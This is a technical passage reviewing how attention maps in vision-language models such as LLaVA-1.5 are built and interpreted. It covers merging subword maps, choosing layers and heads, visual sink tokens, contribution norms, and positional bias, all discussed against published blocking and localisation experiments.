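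The position of the informative piece also varies from word to word. For example, a tokenizer might cut "bluebird" into "blue" and "bird", and "blueberry" into "blue" and "berry". After the model writes "blue", the choice between "bird" and "berry" still depends on the image. The log-likelihood ratio would detect this dependence, whereas a rule that always takes the first piece would miss it.

### Words in the question

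For a word in the user's question, the last piece's attention map may be the best one to use. A decoder position can't attend to later positions, so the position of "Dal" has no information about whether "Dalmatian" or "Dallas" is coming, and the model can't have the whole word until "ian".

Research on text-only language models suggests that they join the pieces of a word in their early layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that in layers 1 and 2 of Llama2-7B, split words attended more to their own earlier pieces than single-token words did to the tokens before them. The reverse was true in layers 3 to 17. Kaplan and colleagues take this to mean that the model first gathers the pieces and then works with a representation of the whole word.

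*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports this account with an experiment on artificially split words that share an ending, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Copying layer 1's attention output at the ending from one word's run into the other's closed 50.8% of the gap between the two runs' representations at layer 30. For ordinary two-word phrases that share a second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same operation closed only 6.2% of the gap.

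These experiments make it hard to justify an average that gives "Dal", which the model processes before the rest of the word, the same weight as "ian". But they involved no images, so they don't establish that the last piece of a question word gives the most faithful map.

### Other ways to merge the pieces

The table below applies several alternatives to the weights for "Dalmatian". Each result is rescaled to sum to 1.

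| Rule | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece only | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Last piece only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Sum of the pieces | 0.115 | 0.654 | 0.154 | 0.077 |
| Largest weight at each patch | 0.095 | 0.762 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Largest weight at each patch, after renormalising each piece | 0.109 | 0.348 | 0.435 | 0.109 |
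| Renormalised pieces weighted by log-likelihood ratio | 0.102 | 0.788 | 0.057 | 0.053 |

Summing the pieces' maps gives the same result as averaging them once the map is rescaled, because the sum is the average multiplied by the number of pieces. Without rescaling, the summed map would look brighter for a word with more pieces.

Taking only the first piece is common in work on text. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) represents each split word by the vector of its first piece, so the vector for "art" represents "artist". This is more defensible in BERT than in a VLM's decoder, because BERT attends in both directions and the vector for "art" can include information from "##ist". In the decoder, the first piece of a question word cannot attend to the later pieces.

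Taking the maximum keeps a patch bright even if it was bright for only one piece. It also keeps stray bright spots from every piece, so words with more pieces can end up with more of them.

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of maximum. It makes maps without using attention weights and scores each one by its overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. A word with several tokens gets the score of whichever token overlaps best. This grades maps when the right region is already known, but it can't produce a map for a new image. It is also generous, because only one token has to match the outline. The word would score well if the outline covered the top right patch, because of "Dal", and perfectly if it covered the bottom left, because of "ian". Li and colleagues say that their scores measure plausibility rather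 than faithfulness.

Weighting the pieces by their log-likelihood ratios would extend the selection rule of Xing and colleagues, who only keep or drop tokens. It requires one more pass through the model, with the blurred image, and a way to handle negative ratios, which occur when blurring makes a token more likely. Setting them to zero is the simplest choice. The ratio measures how much a piece depended on the image but not which part it depended on, so the weighting does not correct a misleading attention map.

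A search for studies comparing merging rules on VLMs found only one, and its comparison was informal. Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Li and colleagues to Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions of paintings in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*. They compared three rules on a subset of the maps: the average, the first token only and the maximum at each patch. They preferred the average because it gave the most spatially coherent maps. The first token could miss the distinctive part of an expression when that part came later, and the maximum picked up false peaks that spread the map too far.

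This comparison can't settle which rule is most faithful, because coherence shows only that a map is plausible. The search found no study that tests merging rules for attention maps against the model's behaviour. Without such a test, it is reasonable to look at the maps of the separate pieces before trusting the merged one, since the choice of rule hardly matters if they agree.

### Longer words have blurrier maps

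Averaging tends to spread a map out. Entropy measures this spread, and can be scaled so that 0 means all the weight is on one patch and 1 means the weight is even across all patches. The entropy of an average map is never lower than the average entropy of the maps that went into it. After renormalising, the maps for "Dal", "mat" and "ian" have entropies of 0.51, 1 and 0, with a mean of about 0.50, while the average of the three maps has an entropy of 0.87.

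A rare word's map can therefore look more diffuse than a common word's only because the tokenizer split the rare word into more pieces. Comparisons between models with different tokenizers have the same problem.

Fanelli and colleagues found that longer expressions had higher entropy in a set of 12,878 expressions from descriptions of 1,000 paintings. Expressions about style also had higher entropy than those about concrete objects (0.965 against 0.953). To rule out length as the cause, they compared expressions with the same number of tokens, including single tokens, which involve no averaging. The difference remained. A claim that a VLM attends more broadly for one kind of word than another needs a similar check for length.

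### Phrases and repeated words

The averaging formula also works for phrases, but it requires knowing which tokens belong to each phrase. Cao and colleagues use spaCy, a language-processing tool, to find noun phrases and match them to the output tokens. Fanelli and colleagues give a separate language model a numbered list of the description's tokens and ask for the numbers that make up each expression, up to a limit of ten tokens.

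A plain average over a phrase's tokens gives more weight to words that are split into more tokens. If "spotted" is one token and "Dalmatian" is three, "Dalmatian" accounts for three quarters of the average for "spotted Dalmatian". Averaging the token maps within each word first, and then averaging the word maps, gives each word half the weight. Including an article such as "a" adds another map that may have little to do with the object.

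A method can also leave out uninformative tokens before merging the maps. *Attention-driven GUI Grounding* (2024) describes a way to find a button or other element on a screen from a written request. The method selects the text tokens that describe the element and averages their maps. It then finds the connected region with the highest average relevance and uses its centre as the predicted location.

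Each occurrence of a repeated word needs its own map. In "A dog is chasing another dog", the two uses of "dog" have different query positions and may refer to different animals. Averaging their maps would produce one map with two bright areas and hide which mention went with which animal. A script that searches the answer for the text "dog" may also return the first mention both times. Numbering the tokens, as Fanelli and colleagues do, avoids that mistake.

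Repetition causes a further problem for methods that compare a token with earlier ones. Li and colleagues subtract the maps of related earlier tokens from the current map, to remove what the current token has picked up from the text. If "dog" appears twice, subtracting the first map from the second could erase the dog itself, so they exclude identical earlier tokens from the subtraction. Their rule compares tokens rather than words, so if "strawberry" and "blueberry" both end in the token "berry", the second "berry" counts as a repetition even though the fruit is different.

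### What "word-level concept" means

A merged map is sometimes called the map of a "word-level concept", where the concept is a label that a person or program has given to a group of tokens. The formula averages any group of tokens into a map, including "by Leon" or every second token in the answer, so a map for "Leonardo da Vinci" is not evidence that the model treats the name as a single unit.

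Other research uses "concept" to mean something found inside the model. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) learns a dictionary of recurring components from a multimodal model's internal vectors. It calls each component a concept and illustrates it with images and words, though people still have to interpret it. For the tokens "Dog" and "Cat", components that match both images and words begin to appear around layers 20 to 25.

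The categories that Fanelli and colleagues use, such as "style" and "concrete visual object", are also labels for groups of tokens. A separate language model assigned them from the finished description, without access to the painting or the VLM's internal workings.

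## Which layer and which heads should be read?

Before merging the maps of a word's pieces, one has to choose which layer and heads to take them from. The 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every token has 1,024 possible maps. The architecture rules out some of these as explanations of the answer, and experiments on where image information moves help to choose among the rest.

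### What final-layer attention can affect

In the notation of *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which leaves out some rescaling, decoder layer l updates the vector at position i with two additions:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + fᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Here a is the output of the attention step and f is the output of the feed-forward network. The formula shows why the final layer's weights at a question word can't affect the answer:

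1. The attention weights at position i go into aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, so within layer l they change the vector at position i and no other.
2. Other positions can pick up the change in layer l + 1, which computes its keys and values from the updated vectors.
3. The final layer has no layer above it, so a change there can reach only the next-token prediction, which the model discards at every prompt position except the last.

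Suppose the question contains the word "Dalmatian". Replacing the final layer's attention weights at that word with random numbers would not change the answer at all. Later positions do use the final layer's keys and values at "Dalmatian", but the layer computes those from its input, before its attention step.

At a word in the answer, by contrast, the final-layer weights help to choose the next token. If the model writes "A Dalmatian", the weights at "A" help to choose "Dal". They can influence "mat" and everything after it only by changing that choice. Even for "Dal", the final layer makes only the last of 32 attention additions to the vector, and the earlier 31 may already have determined the choice.

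In the second-to-last layer, the attention weights at a question word can affect the answer only if a later position attends to that word in the final layer.

Image information can therefore reach the answer directly, when the predicting position attends to the image tokens, or indirectly, when the question words attend to the image tokens and the predicting position attends to the question words. A map drawn at the predicting position shows only the direct route, whichever layer is used.

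### Short answers get most of their image information through the question

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* measures both routes by attention blocking, which sets chosen attention weights to zero while the model runs. It tests four LLaVA models on questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?". The six question types average about 920 image-question pairs each, and the analysis keeps only those that the model answered correctly.

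For each layer, the experiments block one kind of connection in a window of nine layers around it. They record the relative change in the probability of the answer, 100 × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities before and after blocking. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers.

| Blocked connection | Layers where it mattered | Fall in the answer's probability |
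|---|---|---|
| Last position reading from the question | Middle | Up to about 30% |
| Last position reading from the image | Hardly any | Negligible, except a slight fall for one question type |
| Question reading from the image | 0 to 4 | About 60% on average |
| Question reading from the image | Around 10 | About 21% on average for four types, less for the other two |

For these questions, the direct route from the image to the last position contributes little to the answer. The question words collect most of the image information used in the answer many layers earlier, so a map drawn at the last position would miss it.

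Most of the first fall for the question words comes from blocking the patches outside the objects named in the question, and most of the second comes from blocking the objects' own patches. The paper concludes that the question words first take in information from the whole scene and then from the relevant objects. A map from the first few layers could therefore be diffuse and still show attention that the answer depended on.

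Another experiment applies the model's output step to the last position's vector after every layer, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The probability of the lowercase answer, such as "wood", rises sharply in the middle layers, then falls towards zero as the probability of "Wood" rises. The last layers are therefore partly capitalising a word the model has already chosen, so a final-layer map for "Wood" may have little to do with why the model chose wood over metal.

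The layer numbers are approximate because the window spans nine layers. The questions also name the objects they ask about, so the question words can attend to matching parts of the image. The direct route could matter more when the prompt names no objects.

### Descriptions draw on the image directly, mostly in the middle layers

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, tested this situation with the prompt "describe the image". Their main model was InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, and they used 80 photographs. A language model listed the objects in the original description and in the one written under blocking. They then compared the two lists with an F1 score, which is 1 if the lists match and 0 if they share nothing. Because the matching of objects was imperfect, even harmless interventions scored only about 0.8.

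When the description's tokens couldn't read from the image in any layer, the score fell to 0.4. The model still named the main objects but lost details. For one photograph, it mentioned the pigeons but not the bagel or the plastic spoon. Information about the main objects could only have reached the description through the prompt's tokens. When the prompt's tokens couldn't read from the image, the score was 0, and the model output an apology for being unable to describe images. This shows that the prompt's tokens matter, but it may not show that the description's tokens had no visual information, because the blocking may have triggered a refusal.

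Kaduri and colleagues then allowed access to the image only in layers 20 to 40. The scores were between 0.75 and 0.81, about as good as with no blocking. Blocking everything after layer 40 made hardly any difference.

They also checked where the attention of the description's tokens fell for 231 objects, using outlines from a segmentation model. A layer scored a hit if the brightest point of its map was within 40 pixels (the width of one image token) of the object.

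| Layers | Hits |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 9.7% |
| 10–20 | 18.9% |
| 20–30 | 50.5% |
| 30–40 | 72.8% |
| 40–50 | 26.3% |
| 50–60 | 34.2% |
| 60–70 | 24.8% |
| 70–80 | 31.6% |

In the last ten layers, the brightest point missed the object more than two-thirds of the time. This part of the study focused on objects that disappeared from the description when its tokens lost direct access to the image, which is separate evidence that attention to the image mattered for them. But the blocking covered the whole image, so while the experiment supports reading this model's middle layers, it doesn't prove that any one bright patch produced the word.

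### How much do the late layers use the image?

Deleting the image tokens partway through the model is a more direct test of the late layers. In *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models via Dynamic Visual-Token Exit and Empirical Findings*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this to save computation. Deleting all image tokens at layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5 lowered performance on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, by 0.5% for the 7B model and 0.6% for the 13B model. The model therefore answers almost as well when its final layer has no image tokens from which to draw a map.

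The safe point for deletion depends on the task, so a layer that is too late to matter for one question may still matter for another. Wu and colleagues put this point at layer 16 for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and at layer 25 for TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, ran a similar test on seven models and six benchmarks. They set the vectors of the image tokens to zero at one layer and measured the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply at some early layers but barely changed beyond layers 18 to 20. In four of the models, however, including LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell again at a late layer, such as layer 29. Song and colleagues call this a "review" and suggest that the model looks back at the image before answering.

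That interpretation is open to doubt. If the zeros carry over into later layers, zeroing at layer 25 should also deprive layer 29 of the image, and so do at least as much damage as zeroing at layer 29. The small loss that Wu and colleagues found when they deleted the tokens at layer 24 is another reason for doubt. Unlike deleted tokens, zeroed tokens stay in the sequence and can still take attention weight, so the late drop may come partly from the zeroing itself rather than from the loss of the image.

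Song and colleagues also marked the region needed for the answer in 1,000 TextVQA images, along with irrelevant regions that drew high attention. In LLaVA-1.5, the weight on the needed region rose gradually with depth, while the weight on the irrelevant regions stayed high throughout. This may be consistent with the low hit rates in the late layers of InternVL2-76B, since the needed region can gain weight on average while the brightest point still falls elsewhere.

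To remove the constant bright regions, they subtract an early layer's map from the final layer's. They choose the early layer by its Hellinger distance from the final map, which is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √(Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)²)

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the weights on image token j in the two maps. The distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that don't overlap. The largest distance was usually at layer 2. Showing the model the regions that stand out after the subtraction, together with the original image, raised LLaVA's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 56.3% to 59.2%. The subtracted map evidently finds useful regions, but the gain comes from a second run with a new input, so it can't show that the first answer depended on them.

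The term "final layer" needs checking in a published map because it may not refer to the model's last layer. The formula in this paper sets it to layer 28, although the paper's analysis of LLaVA-1.5 covers 32 layers.

The middle layers aren't always the right ones to read, either. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) reports that late heads had little effect on accuracy in LLaVA models, and that the 7B and 13B versions attend to the image mostly in their middle layers. But a version built on Phi-3, a smaller language model with 3.8 billion parameters, attended heavily to the image in its late layers. The paper suggests that a small model is less able to spread the work over its layers, but it doesn't test this. Naming an object in the prompt also made some heads attend more to the image, including one in layer 30, so the prompt can change which heads are worth reading.

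### One head, a few heads or all of them?

Researchers also disagree about which heads to read. In 2024, Cao and colleagues compared their method, which averages over all layers and heads, with reading single heads. They used DiffLMM, their own variant of LLaVA-1.5 with an additional image encoder. The model described an image, and they passed the brightest point of each phrase's map to a segmentation tool, which outlined the object at that point. They measured grounding mask recall, which is how many of the reference objects the model both named and outlined correctly.

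They tried four heads in each of four layers. The heads were evenly spaced, not chosen for being good at finding objects.

| | Head 1 | Head 9 | Head 17 | Head 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Layer 9 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 9.0 | 28.2 |
| Layer 17 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 27.1 |
| Layer 25 | 5.9 | 34.3 | 27.0 | 15.7 |

The 16 scores average 18.4, and the best is 34.3. The map averaged over all layers and heads scores 46.6. Within a single layer, scores can differ more than fivefold between heads, so you can learn little about a layer from the map of one arbitrary head.

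Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*. They gave ten models a photograph and a phrase for one object in it, and read the attention weights at the phrase's last token. The average map was too noisy to locate the object, but three well-chosen heads located it accurately.

Their search for good heads used 1,000 examples and had two criteria. The first was that a head had to give enough of its attention to the image, at least 24% on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second was that its map had to be compact. To measure this, they marked every patch with above-average weight and grouped the marked patches that touch into clusters. The spatial entropy is then

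H = −Σₙ P(Cₙ) log P(Cₙ)

where P(Cₙ) is the share of the marked patches that belong to cluster n. A map with a single cluster has an entropy of 0, and one with four equal clusters has an entropy of about 1.39. For each example, they noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and they kept the heads that appeared in these lists most often. They call them localisation heads.

Neither criterion measures whether the cluster is on the right object. A head that always attended to the same corner would score well on compactness in every image. Kang and colleagues therefore compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Heads that had been selected more often tended to produce maps that overlapped better with the object (rank correlation above 0.7 in every model).

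Adding up the maps of the top three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a correct box for 86.5% of the phrases in one standard test. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. Shikra-7B, a model trained to produce boxes, got 87.0%. The next table shows how the result depended on the selection of heads. Its scores measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines.

| Heads used | Model | Overlap score |
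|---|---|---|
| Best head | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 |
| Best three | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.2 |
| Best five | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.4 |
| Best three by both criteria | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 76.1 |
| Best three by attention to the image only | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 19.3 |
| Best three by compactness only | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.7 |
| Best three by both criteria, chosen anew for each image | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.8 |

*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the two criteria, using five models and 1,500 TextVQA examples. A head can give most of its attention to the image but spread it evenly, in which case its attention map doesn't pick out any location.

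### Why both findings can be true

Cao and colleagues tested 16 heads out of about a thousand, at fixed intervals, so they could easily have missed a handful of good ones. The two best heads that Kang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B are both in layer 14, which wasn't among the layers in the 2024 comparison. Cao and colleagues noticed that a few heads in the intermediate layers had well-localised maps, but they had no labelled objects with which to pick such heads, so they averaged across heads instead.

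Averaging can also work well with many mediocre maps. If most heads give the object a little extra weight and their errors fall in different places, the errors partly cancel and the object remains. Errors that many heads share don't cancel. Cao and colleagues remove some of these by subtracting the average map of the whole answer, which raised the score from 44.1 to 46.6.

The two methods also use the maps differently. Cao and colleagues need only the brightest point, because the segmentation tool supplies the outline. Their score dropped to 36.5 when they gave the tool the whole map instead. Kang and colleagues need a map whose bright area has roughly the right shape. An average map can have its peak in the right place but still be too noisy to show that shape. The scores of 46.6 and 74.2 can't be compared because they come from different tasks and measures.

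Both studies test a map's plausibility by checking whether it covers the object that the text names. A head can reliably attend to the dog even if the answer doesn't depend on the information it takes from there.

### Which heads carry the information?

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured what heads contribute to the answer. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph in one word. They switched a head off by replacing the information it takes from the image with average values.

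Switching off one head at a time told them little. In 80% of cases, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. The likely reason is that heads can stand in for each other. In an invented example, heads A and B each carry enough information for the answer:

| Head A | Head B | Answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 |
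| Off | Off | 0 |

Switching off either head alone has no effect, so a test of single heads would give both an importance of zero. Kim and colleagues instead switch off many different groups of heads and fit a linear formula to the results:

predicted score = b + Σₕ θₕ xₕ

Here xₕ is 1 if head h is on and 0 if it is off, and θₕ is the head's estimated contribution. Fitting the formula to the four rows above gives each head a contribution of 0.5. This method is called head attribution. Across the ten models, the fitted formulas explained at least 77% of the variation in the score on average.

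To check the estimates, they switched all heads off and turned them back on in order of estimated contribution. This order restored 80% of the score with fewer heads than any other they tried, including one that started with the heads that attend most to the image. Starting from the intact model, they had to switch off many more heads to bring the score below 20%, which suggests considerable redundancy, especially in larger models.

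The heads that contributed most were in the middle to late layers, and heads that attended more to the image did not necessarily contribute more. This weakens the case for using localisation heads to explain the answer, since the first criterion for selecting them is attention to the image. A localisation head could still contribute a lot to the answer, however. Testing this would require switching off the localisation heads together and checking whether the answer changes.

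In this study, the information went to the last tokens of the prompt, including the one the model uses to predict its answer. The LLaVA experiments on door materials found almost no such direct flow. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since "What is the main object in the image?" doesn't name a particular object for the question words to attend to.

### Choosing a map before seeing it

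Each of the usual choices answers a different question about the model.

| Choice | What the map can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, predicting position | The last direct reading from the image before the next token | What the position took in earlier, or through the question |
| Final layer, question word | Where the weight went | Any influence on the answer, because it has none |
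| One middle layer | Often the named object, in models where someone has checked | What happens in other layers, or in a model that works differently |
| Average over all layers and heads | Regions that draw attention throughout the model | Which layers and heads mattered, because all count equally |
| Localisation heads | The position of a named object, quite precisely | Whether the answer depended on it |
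| Heads chosen by head attribution | Where the heads that affect the answer attend | Which of the patches they attend to mattered |

Trying several layers and keeping the best-looking map is risky, because with enough maps one will look right by chance. Suppose an object covers 5% of an image and the brightest point of each layer's map falls at random. With 32 layers, the chance that at least one peak lands on the object is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. With 1,024 separate heads, about 51 peaks would land on it. These numbers are only illustrative, since real maps aren't random or independent, but someone who expects a map to highlight the object will probably find a layer where it does.

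A map picked because it shows the dog can't serve as evidence that the model looked at the dog, since any map without the dog would have been rejected. Picking maps this way would also hide the most interesting failures. If the model answered correctly because of the red lead, a person would be most tempted to discard the map that shows the lead.

The remedy is to choose the layer and heads using other images and then keep them, whatever the new map looks like. In tests by Kang and colleagues, fixed heads located objects better than heads chosen anew for each image (76.1 against 63.8). Blocking experiments with the same model and the same kind of question are an even better basis for the choice, because they identify layers that affect the answer, regardless of how the map looks. If researchers have already compared several layers, they can publish all the maps so that readers can see how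 much the result depends on the layer.

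## Why can a patch with a high attention weight matter little to the answer?

Suppose a VLM answers "A dog", and its attention map has a bright patch on the dog's head. To conclude that the dog's head explains the answer, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. The weight measures how much the model took from the patch's image token.
2. The image token still holds the content of its own patch.
3. The model needed what it took.
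4. With different attention weights, the model would have given a different answer.

Each of these can be false even when the map looks perfect. Researchers have tested in VLMs whether a patch's attention weight reflects how much the model takes from it, but most experiments with alternative weights come from a 2019 debate about text models.

### Visual sink tokens

The clearest examples of patches with high attention weight but little effect on the answer are the visual sink tokens, which show up as bright spots in the same places whatever the word is. The cause is probably in the image tokens themselves, so Kang and colleagues examined the tokens' vectors inside the decoder.

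The sinks' vectors have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B are 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. The start token, which also draws heavy attention in text-only models, has extreme values in the same two dimensions. The language model that LLaVA-1.5 descends from also has extreme values there, so the VLM seems to have inherited the behaviour. In other models, the extreme values are in other dimensions, such as 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

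To identify sinks automatically, Kang and colleagues compute

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √((1/D) Σₖ xₖ²)

where x is the token's vector, D is its length, k runs over all its dimensions and the maximum is over the sink dimensions d only. An image token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, this means that a single number supplies about 10% of the squared length, when an average number would supply about 0.02%. In 100 questions from a benchmark called MME, the image tokens with high attention weights fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low φ and one with high φ.

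The extreme values appear in layer 2 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and last until the final layer, so a final-layer map will usually contain sinks. Most of the sinks are in the background, as Kang and colleagues report, but so are most of the image tokens. In one set of photographs with outlined objects, the background contained 90.5% of sinks and 82.9% of all image tokens. In another, it contained 93.7% of sinks and 90.5% of all image tokens.

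### Does the model use what it reads from the sinks?

Kang and colleagues blocked the text positions in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to the sinks and tested the model on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The score barely changed, but it dropped considerably when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens instead.

The comparison with random tokens is imperfect because, as Kang and colleagues note, they drew new random tokens in every layer, while the sinks are more consistent across layers. With eight tokens blocked per layer, 32 random draws would block about 208 of the 576 image tokens at least once, although usually in only one layer. Kang and colleagues also warn that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. The image tokens could also still attend to the sinks, so some information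 may have reached the text indirectly. The result still shows that the model answers these questions about as well when the text can't attend to the sinks directly.

A second measurement helps to explain why. An attention weight multiplies a value vector, and the map doesn't show how long that vector is. Kang and colleagues therefore compute the contribution norm, a measure from Kobayashi and colleagues (2020):

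cᵢⱼ = ‖αᵢⱼ xⱼ W‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖xⱼ W‖

Here xⱼ is the vector of image token j as it enters the layer, and the matrix W turns it into what the head would add to the reading position's vector. The double bars stand for length. In an invented example:

| Patch | Attention weight | Length of the transformed value | Contribution norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the lawn (a sink) | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Dog's head | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
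| Dog's back | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

The corner of the lawn is six times as bright as the dog's head on the attention map, but on a map of contributions the head is more than three times as bright as the corner. The sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B follow the same pattern. They have high attention weights but contribute much less on average than other image tokens.

A common explanation is that softmax forces each head's weights to sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful, and weight on a token with a near-zero value adds little to the head's output. Another experiment by Kang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they moved 60% of the weight on all sinks, including the text ones, to the other image tokens in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers. The sinks may therefore serve a function in the model even though they supply little content.

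The contribution norm is a better guide than the raw weight to how much a head took from a patch, but it measures only the length of what the head adds and ignores the direction. Two contributions of length 0.10 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long contribution may be unrelated to the word the model is about to write.

It doesn't always remove the dominance of a few tokens, either. *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (Wei, Shi and Inoue, 2024) used the same kind of measure on LLaVA-1.5 and another VLM, InstructBLIP. The first five tokens still scored far higher than the others in every layer. The paper sometimes calls these the first tokens and sometimes the first visual tokens, which aren't the same in LLaVA-1.5, where text comes before the image. If the five include the start token, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks contribute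 almost nothing.

### Correcting a map for sinks

The simplest correction is to set the weights on the sinks to zero before drawing the map, which Kang and colleagues suggest would make it more reliable. This requires knowing the model's sink dimensions. If a sink lies on an object, the correction also leaves a hole in the map where part of the object should be.

Another option is to choose heads that give little weight to sinks. For each head, Kang and colleagues compute the non-sink share:

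r = (weight on image tokens that are not sinks) / (weight on all image tokens)

They first discard heads that give less than 20% of their attention to the image. If a head gives 0.40 of its attention to the image, including 0.30 to sinks, then the share of its image attention outside the sinks is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. For a head that gives 0.25 to the image, including only 0.02 to sinks, the share is 0.23/0.25, or 0.92. Only the second head would pass the 0.8 threshold they use for general questions, even though it attends less to the image.

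They also tested whether the selected heads matter by blocking them from reading the image. This lowered the POPE score more than blocking random heads did, while blocking all the other heads had little effect. These results are good evidence that the selected heads carry image information in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they do not show which of the patches those heads attend to affected the score.

The selected heads also change from token to token. In an answer about a Subway restaurant, more heads passed the threshold for "Sub" than for "in", a word the model could have supplied without the image.

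Cao and colleagues subtract the answer's average map from each token's map, which requires no access to the vectors. This removes the bright spots that stay constant across tokens, but also any real object that the model uses for every token. The next table shows invented weights for the answer "dog chasing ball", treated as three tokens.

| | Sink | Dog | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
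| "chasing" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "ball" | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "dog" minus average | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| "chasing" minus average | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| "ball" minus average | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The subtraction works well for "dog" and "ball". For "chasing", it leaves nothing above zero, even though the dog received half as much weight as the sink. A map corrected this way shows what is distinctive about a word, which may be only a small part of what the model used to write it.

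Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, take the final layer's attention map for a word in the prompt, average it over heads, subtract the mean map of the two special marker tokens on either side of the word, and set negative values to zero. They prove that this removes the shared bias, but the proof assumes that the markers' maps contain no information about the target and differ from that bias only by errors that average out to zero. If a marker has collected information about the whole scene, the subtraction will also remove some of that information.

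On photographs with outlined object parts, 9.67% of the total brightness of their maps for Qwen2-VL-7B fell on the right part, compared with 8.47% for the best of the other methods they tested. This score measures plausibility, and final-layer attention at a prompt word can't affect the answer in any case.

Chen and colleagues chose prompt words because the map for an answer word changes with the words before it. In their example, the request is for a duck's neck, but the map highlights its wing. They treat this dependence on context as contamination. But a map meant to explain the answer may need to reflect it, since the model's earlier words can change what image information is relevant to the next word.

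### Position and padding

A patch's position in the image can also raise its weight. In *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that tokens later in the sequence get more attention on average. Because the image tokens come in reading order, patches near the bottom of the image tend to get more attention.

Zhao and colleagues work on pruning, which deletes image tokens with low attention weights to save computation. They assume that each weight is the product of a position effect and a content effect, and they fit the position effect with a curve:

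f(x) = μ e^(σx)

Here x runs from 0 at the first image token to 1 at the last, μ sets the overall level and σ measures the strength of the bias. Dividing each weight by f(x) gives the corrected weight. The function f(x) is e^σ times as large at the last token as at the first. The published values of σ give the following last-to-first ratios for four pruning methods on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs.

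| Pruning method | σ for attention | Last token relative to first | σ for how often a token is kept | Last token relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 0.91 | 2.5 | 2.56 | 12.9 |
| PyramidDrop | 1.29 | 3.6 | 2.48 | 11.9 |
| SparseVLM | 1.37 | 3.9 | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| HiMAP | 0.99 | 2.7 | 2.90 | 18.2 |

All four methods favour later tokens, though they use attention in slightly different ways. The bias is much stronger in the tokens they keep than in the weights, because even a modest bias in the weights moves many tokens across the cut-off. Someone who looks only at the brightest spots of a map applies the same kind of cut-off. With FastV's value of 0.91, a bottom-corner patch with a weight of 0.020 has a corrected weight of about 0.008, less than that of a top-corner patch with a weight of 0.010.

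An average over many images can't separate a position bias from the effect of what photographs show, since they may have more of interest in their lower half, with sky at the top and objects on the ground. But Zhao and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy. When FastV kept 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 image tokens, correcting for position raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 59.6 to 61.7. This suggests that FastV had been keeping less useful patches when it relied on the uncorrected weights.

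The blank strips of padding that make an image square also often become sinks. Filling them with random noise didn't help, and filling them with a mirror image of the picture moved the sinks onto real background. Setting the attention weights on the padding to zero works better.

The two corrections seem to overlap. On three benchmarks, FastV's average score rose from 62.0 to 64.0 with the position correction, to 64.2 with the padding correction and to 64.6 with both. Since landscape photographs have a strip of padding along the bottom, some of the measured position bias may come from the padding.

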